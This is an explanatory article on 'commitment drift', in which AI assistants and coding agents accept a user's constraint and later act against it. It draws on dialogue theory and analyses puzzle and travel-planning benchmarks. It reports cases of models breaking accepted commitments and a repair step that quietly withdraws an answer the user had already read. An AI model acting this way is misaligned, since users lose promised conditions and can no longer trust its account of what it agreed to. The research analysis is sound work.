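# Commitment drift in AI assistants and coding agents

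## What is commitment drift?

Commitment drift is a failure in which an AI assistant or coding agent accepts a constraint, a decision or a promise during a conversation and later replies or acts against it, although nobody has withdrawn it. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, gives two examples. A travel assistant confirms "no flights on Sunday" and later proposes a Sunday itinerary. A coding agent acknowledges that a variable has a new name and later uses the old one.

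Both examples are illustrations that Kawada introduces with "might" and did not measure. The experiments used scheduling, seating and logic-grid puzzles, where drift made up 98 to 100% of the errors that four Qwen3 and gpt-oss models still made after a repair step. Kawada expects drift to dominate in open conversation too, but lists this as an open question.

### The vocabulary, in one short dialogue

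An invented conversation is enough to define the terms. A traveller asks an assistant built on a language model for help finding a flight from Berlin to Lisbon between Friday and Monday.

A *turn* is one message from the user and the assistant's reply. In the first turn, the traveller writes "Lisbon, please, but no flights on Sunday", and the assistant answers "Understood, no flights on Sunday." A *constraint* is a condition that rules out some answers. Here, "no flights on Sunday" rules out one of the four possible days.

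The *context window* is the text a model can take in when it writes a reply, and it has a maximum size. By the thirtieth turn, the line about Sunday may be far back in the window or outside it. An *agent* is a model with access to tools, so its output changes something beyond the conversation. When an agent writes "I have booked seat 14C", it is reporting a purchase, which is harder to take back than a suggestion.

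A *ledger* is the software's explicit record of the commitments in force, stored separately from the conversation text. Its entry for this traveller might read "flight day is not Sunday; accepted in turn 1; in force". Without a ledger, the conversation is the only record of what the assistant accepted.

In turn thirty-one the assistant writes: "The cheapest flight leaves on Sunday at 9:40."

### Four conditions

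That last reply is commitment drift because four things are true of it:

1. The assistant accepted the commitment. It wrote "Understood".
2. The commitment is still in force. The traveller never said that Sunday would do after all.
3. The commitment applies to the present reply. The assistant is proposing a flight; a reply about museum hours on Sunday would not touch the constraint.
4. The reply breaks the commitment.

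A model can accept a rule by following it, without saying so. In one of Kawada's transcripts, the model Qwen3-8B had to seat seven people around a table. The first message put Karen in position 3, and the model seated her there. It never wrote "I accept", but seating her correctly counted as acceptance. In the fourth turn, after new rules about other guests, the model moved her to position 4. The new rules didn't force this move, because Kawada's puzzle generator adds a constraint only if at least one valid arrangement remains.

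The same transcript contains another error, but this one is hard to call a broken commitment. In the second turn, the user said that Charlie must not sit next to Frank, and the model's reply put them side by side. The model had not yet done anything to accept the rule. Kawada's formula would count both errors as drift, provided the system had recorded the new rule correctly, because the ledger adds each turn's constraints before the check runs. Kawada's measure is therefore somewhat broader than the four conditions.

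The third condition is easy to check in a puzzle, where every answer is a complete arrangement and every rule applies to all of it. It is harder to check in travel planning. "No flights on Sunday" may or may not rule out a flight that leaves late on Saturday and lands half an hour into Sunday, and the traveller may have meant only the outward journey. Someone has to decide what the commitment covered before anyone can say that a reply broke it.

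### Neighbouring failures

In a *contradiction* the fault lies among the commitments themselves. Suppose the traveller adds "I can't leave before Sunday" and then "I have to be in Lisbon by Sunday night". Together with the ban on Sunday flights, these leave no day at all, and every possible proposal breaks something. Kawada writes $L_t$ for the ledger after turn $t$ and $A_t$ for the answer given in that turn, and separates the two failures like this:

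$$\text{contradiction: } \mathrm{UNSAT}(L_t) \qquad\qquad \text{drift: } \mathrm{SAT}(L_t) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{Satisfies}(A_t, L_t)$$

A set of constraints is *satisfiable* (SAT) if at least one assignment of values meets all of them, and UNSAT if none does. In a case of drift, an answer that met every constraint existed, but the system gave one that didn't. A program that inspects only the ledger will therefore find nothing wrong.

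Some commitments clash only because of circumstances. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, describes Smith, whose obligations to family and work are compatible until Smith's sick daughter has to be picked up during a business negotiation. "No flights on Sunday" and "I have a meeting in Lisbon at eight on Monday morning" are likewise compatible until the Friday and Saturday flights sell out. The ledger then counts as contradictory only if someone has recorded in it that those flights are sold out.

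A legitimate *change of mind* removes the second condition. If the traveller writes "Sunday is fine after all", that is a *release*, the withdrawal of a commitment by someone entitled to withdraw it, and the Sunday flight becomes a good proposal. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), a study of models that turn conversations into database queries, uses "user intent drift" to mean that the user withdraws or replaces an earlier commitment. Drift has occurred if any commitment in the earlier set is missing from the later one ($S_{\text{pre}} \nsubseteq S_{\text{post}}$), so swapping one date for another counts but adding a requirement does not. The term therefore describes a change by the user, which the model is supposed to follow.

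A model can also keep following a requirement that no longer applies. The RELAPSE-Code test, from *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), checks for this. A travel assistant with this fault would go on hiding Sunday flights after it had been released from that commitment. This serves the traveller badly, but it is the reverse of commitment drift because the assistant breaks no commitment still in force. Kawada's puzzles cannot show the difference, because each turn adds constraints to the ledger and none is ever removed. The second condition therefore holds automatically in such a test, whereas someone has to check it in a real conversation.

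An assistant can also misunderstand a constraint from the start. Suppose a traveller rules out Sunday flights, the assistant answers "Noted, no flights on Saturday", and the traveller overlooks the slip. If the assistant later proposes a Sunday flight, the proposal is wrong even though it agrees with everything the assistant accepted. Kawada separates this case from drift by scoring accuracy against the true constraints and drift against the ledger that the system maintains. A misreading therefore lowers the accuracy score but doesn't count as drift.

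A promise the assistant could never have kept, such as "I'll message you if the fare drops" from a program that cannot send messages, was already faulty when the assistant made it, so it is not an example of commitment drift.

Two more papers use "drift" in a different sense. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents' tendency to deviate from an original objective. An agent can stick to its objective and still break a commitment. The Sunday flight, for example, was the cheapest, and a low price may have been the whole objective of the search. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) defines "constraint drift" as a decline in adherence over turns and measures it by having a judge score research proposals from 0 to 4. Any score below 4 counts as drift, even if the proposal only stretches a hard constraint. Kruthof's benchmark, DriftBench,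 has little in common with Kawada's DRIFT-Bench besides the name.

### Commitment stores in dialogue theory

The idea of keeping a running record of what a speaker has accepted long predates language models. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed it in *Fallacies* (1970), a book that explains bad arguments as breaches of the rules of a dialogue. Hamblin reasoned that a speaker who has to stay consistent needs a store of earlier statements to test each new one against, and called this a *commitment-store*. Walton and Johnson (2011), in their *Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on Hamblin, credit this work with founding the field of formal argumentation, which computer scientists later used for programs that negotiate with one another.

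A statement can enter the store in several ways. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) quotes Hamblin's definition, under which speakers are committed to what they state, to what they agree to when someone else states it, and to whatever clearly follows from either. When the assistant says "Understood", it is agreeing to someone else's statement. If that statement was "no flights on Sunday", the assistant is also committed to avoiding an itinerary that leaves on Saturday evening and continues from Madrid by air on Sunday morning, even though nobody mentioned Madrid.

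To remove a commitment from their store, a speaker must explicitly withdraw it, which in Hamblin's system means saying "No commitment S". Later systems made this harder. *A dialogue model of belief* sets out one in which a speaker cannot withdraw a statement once the other party has shown that it follows immediately from the speaker's earlier commitments. When a speaker may retract, and with what consequences, became a main theme of Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) summarises the answer that the rules have to settle which retractions are permissible and which other commitments are removed with them, and that these rules will differ between kinds of dialogue and kinds of commitment. For instance, giving up one premise of an argument can also remove the speaker's commitment to its other premises.

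Krabbe opens with the example of someone who promises to be home at six because guests are coming to dinner, then phones to say it will be more like ten. Without a serious reason, the caller can expect sharp questions, but the retraction is open. Commitment drift lacks that open retraction and is closer to arriving at ten without having phoned.

The theory fits AI assistants only loosely in places. Hamblin's speakers withdraw their own commitments, but the ban on Sunday flights is for the traveller's benefit, and only the traveller has the right to lift it. The theory also deals mostly with claims that a speaker may have to defend in argument. *A dialogue model of belief* distinguishes this kind of commitment from a promise to act, and sets promises aside. "Understood, no flights on Sunday" is closer to a promise. Krabbe connects the two kinds of commitment by arguing that every speech act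 is to some degree binding in the way a promise is, since it makes some later behaviour more fitting than other behaviour.

The distinction between commitment and belief carries over best. Hamblin chose "accepted" over "believed" because "believed" suggested mental states, and he wrote that a speaker's commitment store "need not correspond with his real beliefs". People often concede points for the sake of argument, and the other side may still hold them to the concession. Walton's 1993 paper likewise treats commitment as something to infer from what a person says and does. Programmers had a practical reason to make the same distinction. *A dialogue model of belief* gives the example of a rule under which one program may tell another only what it believes, though a programmer may have no way to establish what the program believes. The same difficulty arises with a language model, and tracking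 commitments instead of beliefs again avoids it, because the transcript shows whether the assistant accepted the constraint, regardless of what happened inside the model.

Suppose the assistant writes "Understood, no flights on Sunday", but its software's ledger records a ban on Saturday flights instead. On Hamblin's view, the assistant is committed to what it wrote, so it breaks a commitment if it then proposes a Sunday flight. A test that checks only the ledger would miss this.

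### Solvers and textual entailment

A *solver* is a program that decides whether a set of formal constraints is satisfiable. Kawada used one named Z3. Let $d$ be the day of the flight, which can be Friday, Saturday, Sunday or Monday. The ledger contains $d \neq \text{Sunday}$, which the solver finds satisfiable because $d$ could be Friday. To test a reply, the software adds it to the ledger as another constraint, $d = \text{Sunday}$, and runs the solver again. The enlarged set is unsatisfiable, so the reply contradicts the ledger. Kawada's "Satisfies" is this second run, and a system that has a solver but skips this run can still miss drift. The solver checks only formulas, so someone or something must first translate "no flights on Sunday" into $d \neq \text{Sunday}$.

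*Textual entailment*, also known as natural language inference, is a relation between two pieces of ordinary text that can be checked without formulas. The first text entails the second if a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. Given the text "The flight leaves on Sunday at 9:40", the Statement "The flight leaves before noon" is *entailed*, "There is no flight on Sunday" is *contradicted*, and "The flight serves breakfast" is *neutral*, because the first text leaves it open. A language model or a smaller trained classifier usually assigns the label, and it can get the label wrong. Kawada suggests tracking commitments this way in open conversation, but did not build such a system. When a check compares a commitment with a reply and returns "contradicted", it has found a possible case of drift, not a contradiction in the ledger, and the commitments may still be consistent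 with each other.

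## What did the solver-checked experiment show?

Kawada gave four language models puzzles, revealing the rules a few at a time, and used a solver to check every answer against all the rules given so far. Even with a repair step, the models got between 31% and 70% of the answers wrong, and nearly all of these errors were drift. Kawada concludes that after repair, models rarely contradict themselves but instead "forget". However, the experiment doesn't show that forgetting caused the errors, and its design left little chance for contradictions to occur.

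### The puzzles

Kawada's benchmark, DRIFT-Bench, contains 1,020 puzzles, of which 816 form the test set. (It is unrelated to the *DRIFT-BENCH* presented at the ICML conference, which tests how agents cope with faulty instructions.) A third of the puzzles are logic grids, in which each of four people gets a different colour, pet and profession. Another third involve scheduling five to seven events, and the rest involve seating six to eight people.

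Each puzzle is a conversation of four to ten turns. In every turn the user adds one to three constraints, and the model has to return a complete answer, such as a seat for every guest. By the last turn, an average of about twelve constraints apply.

A program writes the constraints in advance. Let $C_{1:t}$ stand for everything the user has really asked for up to turn $t$, which Kawada calls the *gold* constraints. Because the program adds only constraints that leave a valid arrangement, a correct answer exists in every turn of every puzzle. Often there are several, and any of them counts:

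$$\mathrm{Correct}(a_t) = \mathrm{Parse}(a_t) \wedge \mathrm{Complete}(A_t) \wedge \mathrm{Satisfies}(A_t, C_{1:t})$$

Here $a_t$ is the text of the model's reply and $A_t$ is the arrangement the software extracts from it. A turn counts as correct only if the reply is in the required format, places every person or event exactly once, and meets every constraint given so far.

### From reply to ledger

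Each turn runs through up to four steps:

1. The *generator*, which is the model under test, reads the user's new constraints and writes an answer.
2. The *extractor*, a separate prompt to a language model, lists the constraints that the user has just introduced, in a fixed formal vocabulary. The software adds them to the ledger $L_t$.
3. The *verifier* runs Z3 on the ledger, and then on the ledger together with the answer.
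4. If the verifier finds a fault, the *repair* step tells the model what type of fault it is and asks for a new answer. It does this at most twice per turn.

The verifier reports a contradiction when $L_t$ is unsatisfiable. It reports drift when $L_t$ is satisfiable but $L_t \cup \Phi(A_t)$ is not, where $\Phi(A_t)$ is the answer rewritten as a set of constraints. It also checks for incomplete answers, unreadable answers and turns in which the extractor found no constraints.

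Kawada compared four ways of running the models. *Direct* asks for only the final answer. *Chain-of-thought* allows up to three short bullet points of reasoning first. *Ledger* puts the recorded constraints into the prompt. *MUS-Repair* does the same and adds the repair step.

### Minimal unsatisfiable subsets

"MUS" stands for *minimal unsatisfiable subset*. This is a group of constraints that cannot all hold together, although they become satisfiable as soon as you take away any one of them:

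$$\mathrm{UNSAT}(U) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{SAT}(U') \text{ for every } U' \subset U$$

Suppose that Ann and Bob each need a slot on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and the ledger contains three constraints:

- Bob is not on Tuesday.
- Bob comes before Ann.
- Ann is on Wednesday.

If Ann is on Wednesday and Bob comes before her, Bob has to be on Tuesday, but another constraint in the ledger rules that out. Removing any one of these three constraints makes a schedule possible. Without "Ann is on Wednesday", for instance, Bob can have Wednesday and Ann Thursday. The three constraints are therefore a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Adding "Carol is on Thursday" would leave the ledger unsatisfiable, but that constraint would not belong to the subset. A repair message that lists the subset shows the model which few entries conflict, out of perhaps a dozen.

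Now suppose nobody asked for Ann to be on Wednesday. The ledger is then satisfiable, so there is no unsatisfiable subset to report. If the model answers "Bob on Tuesday, Ann on Wednesday", that is drift. The repair message indicates only that the answer conflicts with the ledger, and the model has to work out that Bob is in the wrong place. Kawada suggests naming the broken constraint as a future improvement.

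### Accuracy and remaining errors

MUS-Repair was the most accurate method on every model. The table gives the percentage of turns with a correct answer and MUS-Repair's gain, in percentage points, over the best of the other three methods.

| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Ledger | MUS-Repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 30.0 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 38.2 | +6.8 |
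| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 68.7 | +15.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 62.7 | +8.7 |

Seating plans were the hardest puzzles for all four models. With MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-20b got 86% of the scheduling turns right but only 39% of the seating turns. Accuracy also fell as conversations went on. With the same method, gpt-oss-120b dropped from 93% in the first turn to 40% in the tenth, and Qwen3-8B from 72% to 6%.

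The next table breaks down the errors that remained after MUS-Repair. Its last column shows how often the final answer was correct in turns where the verifier had found drift.

| Model | Errors left | Drift | Contradiction | Correct after drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,970 | 3,970 (100%) | 0 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,504 | 3,438 (98.1%) | 66 | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,775 | 1,774 (99.9%) | 1 | 33.3% |
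| gpt-oss-120b | 2,117 | 2,115 (99.9%) | 2 | 21.2% |

For the two Qwen models, retries worked much better on incomplete answers, 66% and 70% of which ended up correct. Kawada's explanation is that a missing guest is a local fault, whereas fixing a broken constraint means rearranging the answer without breaking other constraints.

Besides the open question about ordinary conversation, Kawada lists three limitations. The four models are all open-weight and come from two families, so the strongest commercial systems are missing. Only MUS-Repair produced the logs needed to tell drift from contradiction, so the 98 to 100% figure applies only to that method. Kawada also tried a single repair design, without varying the fault messages or the number of retries.

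### Why there were so few contradictions

The high share of drift is mostly a result of the experiment's set-up rather than a discovery about language models. If the extractor makes no mistakes, the ledger equals the gold constraints, $L_t = C_{1:t}$. The program that generated the puzzle has already ensured that these are satisfiable, so a contradiction cannot occur. Any complete, readable answer that is wrong must then violate the gold constraints, and therefore the ledger, so it counts as drift whatever went wrong inside the model.

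Kawada's prompt tells the extractor to list only constraints from the latest user message and, in general, not to copy the model's solution. A contradiction therefore requires an extraction mistake, such as misreading a constraint or recording part of the model's answer in the ledger. For example, if the model puts Bob on Thursday and the software records this as a commitment, the user's next constraint may clash with it.

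The fault counts fit this account. Across all models and retries, the verifier reported about 38,000 faults, of which only 219 were unsatisfiable ledgers. Qwen3-32B produced 212 of these, which Kawada attributes to "aggressive constraint extraction", and the other three models produced seven in total. Contradictions were rare from the start, so repair did not leave drift behind by removing them.

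MUS-Repair sends the model a minimal unsatisfiable subset only when the ledger is unsatisfiable. On gpt-oss-20b, the verifier reported that fault only twice, yet accuracy rose by 15 points. The gain must have come from the rest of the procedure, which checks the answer against the ledger, reports the type of fault, and allows two more tries. On this model, about 800 of the 2,402 turns with drift ended in a correct answer, which is 14% of all test turns and close to the full 15-point gain.

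When the subsets were used, they helped little. Qwen3-32B had an unsatisfiable ledger in 87 turns. After the retries, the ledger was satisfiable in only 17% of those turns, and the answer was correct in 7%. One reason is that a retry extracts the current turn's constraints again but keeps all earlier entries, so it can't fix a ledger whose earlier entries already contradict each other.

A fairer comparison would have given the other methods the same number of tries. For example, the software could have sampled three answers from the Direct method and kept one that passed the solver's check. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much the fault messages helped beyond the effect of the extra attempts.

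### Did the models forget?

If models forget, they should break a constraint more often the longer ago the user stated it. Kawada's accuracy scores don't measure this directly, because they count an answer as wrong if it broke any constraint, however old. Some of the errors clearly have another cause, since Qwen3-8B under MUS-Repair still got 28% of first turns wrong, when there was nothing earlier to forget. All of its remaining errors count as drift, so about 230 of those 3,970 errors must come from first turns.

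The published transcripts contain similar cases. In one logic grid, the user's first message required Finley's pet to come before Drew's in the list of pets, and Qwen3-8B's first reply put them in the wrong order. Later it made two people chefs, although each person needed a different profession. In a scheduling puzzle, Kawada marks an answer wrong for breaking an "implicit single-slot default" for how long activities last, a rule that appears in none of the user's four turns. The first two errors look like failures to solve the puzzle, and in the third case the model may never have had the rule it was marked wrong for breaking.

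The Ledger method offers a better test. A model that loses track of constraints should do much better with a list of them in the prompt. In fact the list cost Qwen3-8B 3.0 points and gpt-oss-120b 2.1, and it helped Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b by only 2.5 and 1.9. Kawada suggests that the list, which can take up to 3,000 tokens, crowds out space that a small model needs for reasoning. A dozen short constraints should need far less than that, though. And the errors in the drift statistics come from MUS-Repair, which also puts the ledger in the prompt. The models were breaking constraints that the software had just shown them. (Models can also violate constraints that they restate correctly, as Kruthof found.)

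One result does suggest that the models forgot some constraints in long conversations. With the list in the prompt, all four models kept a larger share of their first-turn accuracy up to the tenth turn. For Qwen3-32B, that share rose from 6.5% to 23.6%. The evidence is weak, because the share also rises when first-turn accuracy falls.

Kawada treats the steep decline over ten turns as cumulative forgetting, but each turn also adds constraints, so the tenth answer has many more ways to go wrong than the first. If gpt-oss-120b forgot nothing and always had the same 93% chance of meeting one turn's constraints, its chance of meeting all ten turns' constraints would be $0.93^{10}$, or about 48%, compared with the measured 40%. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives $0.72^{10}$, or about 4%, compared with the measured 6%. This estimate is crude because it treats the constraints as independent,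 which they are not in a seating plan, but it shows that accuracy could fall about this far without any forgetting. Kawada also notes in the discussion that the chance of breaking at least one constraint grows with their number.

Models show a similar collapse in single-message experiments, where there is no earlier turn to forget. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models for short texts under one to twelve constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Even GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, failed more often than not once there were seven. Choosing the best of five attempts, or asking the model to correct itself, let models handle only one or two more constraints. *Empirical Evidence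 of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes, for puzzles such as Sudoku and graph colouring, that models that can state constraints cannot necessarily enforce them when many interact.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against forgetting. The researchers tested 14 models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, on conversations of four to ten turns, the same length as Kawada's. They varied the number of constraints and the number of turns separately, so they could distinguish the two effects. In the part of the test that programs can check, conversation length made no detectable difference. Models met constraints from the opening turn as often as constraints stated just before the final answer. But fully correct answers fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three.

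The comparison is limited because that part of the test has at most three constraints per conversation, far fewer than a late turn in DRIFT-Bench. Also, a different model had written the assistant's earlier replies in advance, so most of the models were not being held to anything they had said themselves. Xu and colleagues add that results may differ in much longer conversations, citing another benchmark, SEQUOR, in which accuracy falls over 50 turns.

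Conversation itself can also cause failures. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations that models consistently failed and put all of the user's facts, constraints and requests into a single prompt. A substantial proportion of the failures disappeared. In one type of scenario, the user's request keeps growing, for example from a beginner's Excel inventory sheet to a company-wide system. The model may notice the problem early, but it gives way step by step and ends up writing a plan for something the user cannot build in the time available. It is more likely to object when it sees all the requirements at once. Chen and colleagues think the model's intermediate replies lead it to give way, which is a different mechanism from forgetting. In their main test, nine models passed 87 to 96% of the scenarios that mostly require keeping track of several constraints.

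DRIFT-Bench has no such single-prompt control, but adding one would be simple. The control would give gpt-oss-120b all the constraints from a ten-turn puzzle in one message. If accuracy stays near 40%, the puzzle is too hard for the model. If accuracy rises well above that, spreading the constraints over ten turns causes some of the errors.

There are other reasons to suspect that solving was the bottleneck. Kawada's prompts allow the models little or no written reasoning in their replies, and reasoning helps with this kind of task. In Xu and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-120b went from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Newer models are also much better at constraint puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved a set of hard Sudoku variants. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek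 V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 had solved none from an earlier version of the set. These models were given each puzzle all at once, so the result doesn't measure drift over a conversation. But if most of the drift in DRIFT-Bench is failed puzzle-solving, models like the newer ones should show far less of it.

### Checking answers against each other

Contradictions are much more common when the software records the model's answers as commitments. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models a "case file" of fixed facts and rules, followed by about five related questions. For each question the model had to say whether the case file *entails* a statement, *contradicts* it or leaves it *unknown*. The software then added the answer to the set of formulas that the solver checks:

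$$B_t = \phi(P) \wedge \psi(q_1, a_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \psi(q_t, a_t)$$

Here, $\phi(P)$ is the case file in formal notation and $\psi(q_i, a_i)$ is the commitment that follows from the model's answer $a_i$ to question $q_i$. The answer "entailed" adds the statement, "contradicted" adds its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing. When $B_t$ becomes unsatisfiable, the solver identifies a set of conflicting commitments, and the model gets up to two attempts to repair them.

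On DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of question sets with fully consistent answers from 0.56 to 0.94. On gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, the share rose from 0.46–0.55 to 0.88–0.92. The accuracy of individual answers improved less, from 0.80 to 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1.

Both experiments used gpt-oss-120b. In Kawada's experiment, 2 of the model's 2,117 remaining errors were contradictions, while in Salla and colleagues' experiment, 48% of its answer sets contradicted themselves or the case file before any checking. The experiments differ in both their tasks and what they record. Kawada's ledger is meant to hold only the user's constraints, which are consistent by design, but Salla and colleagues also record the model's answers.

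Their check can detect drift, although they don't use the word. It adds an answer to the record and runs the solver, which is the same operation as Kawada's test of $L_t \cup \Phi(A_t)$.

A consistency check cannot detect an answer that is wrong but consistent. If the facts leave a question open and the model answers "entailed", the answer is wrong but contradicts nothing. The answer "unknown" never contradicts anything, so a system that always gave it would get a perfect consistency score. This matters because the software falls back on "unknown" when repair fails. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, and conclude that the gains do not come from abstaining.

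That is hard to reconcile with the results for the paper's simpler variant, which replaces clashing answers with "unknown" and doesn't try to repair them. In the eight-model comparison, this variant made an extra 30% of DeepSeek-R1's answer sets consistent. Each of those sets must have gained at least one "unknown". With five questions per set, that should raise the overall share of "unknown" answers by about six points, but the reported rise is one point.

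The check also misses commitments that the repair step removes. In one of Salla and colleagues' examples, the model's first answer is that two meetings may overlap, and a later question about room capacity exposes a conflict. The repair step then changes the first answer to "unknown", which makes the record consistent again, but the user has already read that answer and may have acted on it. If a travel assistant stored its promise of "no flights on Sunday" in the same way, the repair step could delete it, and a Sunday flight would pass the check. The repair step can't remove a constraint in the case file, because it can withdraw only the model's own answers.

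## How well do travel assistants keep earlier constraints?

Travel benchmarks resemble the Sunday flight example more than puzzles do, because the user adds and changes requests over several messages and the assistant has to update the itinerary. In the most detailed of these tests, the best of 18 models kept 77% of the earlier requirements that still applied, and the weakest kept 10%. These figures count a dropped requirement the same as one the model never met, so they are not rates of commitment drift. Replies that contain no itinerary probably also lower the scores.

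### A ledger that the model cannot see

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 153 generated dialogues with 570 user turns, set in 40 Chinese cities. The agent gets a short profile of the traveller and 11 tools for looking up trains, flights, hotels, restaurants, attractions and weather. In each turn it must either produce a full itinerary, ask a clarifying question or report that no solution exists.

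Before a user message is worded, a program fixes a *hidden state* for that turn, which only the evaluator sees. It lists the hard constraints in force, the preferences that follow from the traveller's profile, and conditions such as rain or a closed attraction. It is in effect a ledger, and the hard constraints in it change like this:

$$H_t = (H_{t-1} \cup N_t) \setminus R_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the set of hard constraints in force after turn $t$, $N_t$ is what the user adds in that turn, and $R_t$ is what the user revises or cancels. All other constraints stay in force. Kawada's puzzles could only add constraints, but $H_t$ can also shrink, so a model loses no points for dropping a constraint the user has cancelled.

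Trip+ derives two scores from the hidden state. *Request fulfilment* is the share of new or revised requirements that the reply meets. *Intent preservation* is the share of earlier requirements still in force that the reply meets. The first turn has no earlier requirements, so it doesn't count towards intent preservation.

In one dialogue, a couple from Beijing ask for a four-day trip to Shenzhen with return flights, one room in the city's highest-rated hotel, a meal at the restaurant closest to a museum, and a total cost between 5,400 and 7,200 yuan. Their next message asks for a botanical garden on the third day, "while keeping every earlier requirement unchanged". The hidden state now lists six constraints to preserve: the dates, the flights, the number of rooms, the hotel, the restaurant and the budget. If we don't count the profile and the weather, a model that added the garden but moved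 the couple to a cheaper hotel would score 100% on request fulfilment and five out of six on intent preservation.

Chen and colleagues print a model's plan for this dialogue to show the format, but do not say whether it is correct. The plan puts the garden on the third day, keeps the dates and costs 6,554.90 yuan. Whether it also keeps the hotel constraint depends on the ratings in the database.

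### Scores for 18 models

The table gives percentages, sorted by intent preservation. "Right kind of reply" is the share of turns in which the model correctly chose whether to give a plan, ask a question or report that there was no solution. The last column covers only plans the model produced when a plan was due.

| Model | Intent preservation | Request fulfilment | Right kind of reply | Hard constraints met in valid plans |
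|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 77.0 | 73.8 | 85.4 | 90.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 76.4 | 67.1 | 89.3 | 64.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 74.9 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 87.0 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 66.6 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 68.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.1 | 67.3 | 84.4 | 79.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 65.3 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 71.8 |
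| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.2 | 63.1 | 84.9 | 72.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.9 | 59.9 | 83.9 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.7 | 54.2 | 77.0 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.9 | 55.9 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 49.2 | 57.7 | 77.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 42.2 | 48.8 | 78.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 37.6 | 43.5 | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| GLM-4-32B | 31.6 | 46.6 | 50.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24.6 | 45.5 | 69.1 | 45.9 |
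| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10.3 | 20.3 | 33.7 | 72.4 |

The seven models at the top of the table did at least as well on old requirements as on new ones, which suggests that forgetting is not their main problem. Most of the others did worse on old requirements, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored only about half as high on them as on new ones. The comparison is rough because request fulfilment also covers the opening message, in which everything is new.

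Much of the spread seems to come from models giving the wrong kind of reply. The paper's main text implies that intent preservation is measured only on turns where the model correctly produced a plan, but its appendix says that it is measured on every reply. The numbers fit the appendix better. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B met 72% of the hard constraints in its valid plans, so those same plans seem unlikely to have kept only 10% of the earlier requirements. The 10% is easier to explain if every reply counts, because the model gave the right kind of reply in only a third of turns, and a reply without an itinerary cannot meet any requirements.

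GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern more mildly. It ranks third for hard constraints in valid plans but twelfth for intent preservation, and it gave the wrong kind of reply in a quarter of turns. An unnecessary question may annoy the traveller, but it doesn't break a commitment. Hy3-preview's results are harder to explain. It kept 76% of earlier requirements overall, but its valid plans met only 65% of hard constraints. The two columns evidently cover different checks.

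The four models at the bottom also all ran on the researchers' own machines, by default with a context window of 32,768 tokens. Long search results could have filled that window and left no room for the early messages. But Gemma-4-31B did well under the same default, so the window cannot be the whole explanation.

### Which constraints the best model broke

Trip+ reports scores by turn only for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview. In four-turn dialogues where the traveller's needs keep changing, the model's intent preservation fell to 71% in the last turn. When a disruption such as bad weather forced a new plan, the model identified the need to revise the itinerary in 90% of cases. The revised plans met only 60% of the new requirements and kept 77% of the old ones.

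Chen and colleagues interpret the drop to 71% as the model beginning to forget earlier requests. The drop is somewhat better evidence of forgetting than Kawada's falling accuracy, because intent preservation is an average over constraints, so a longer list alone doesn't lower it. But a longer list can still make the trip harder to plan.

The constraints the model broke suggest a planning problem. In its valid plans, it met at least 95% of the requirements on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but 84% of those on restaurants, 82% on transport and 81% on attractions. If the model had lost track of the opening message, it should have got the dates and the number of travellers wrong as well. It did worse on requirements that call for a search and a choice, such as finding the closest restaurant that is open at the right time.

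A ban on Sunday flights would count as a transport requirement. At least one transport error appeared in 24% of the model's valid plans. This is the closest figure in Trip+ to a failure rate for the Sunday example, but it also includes errors in first-turn plans and mistakes such as the wrong class of seat.

### Budgets and late requests

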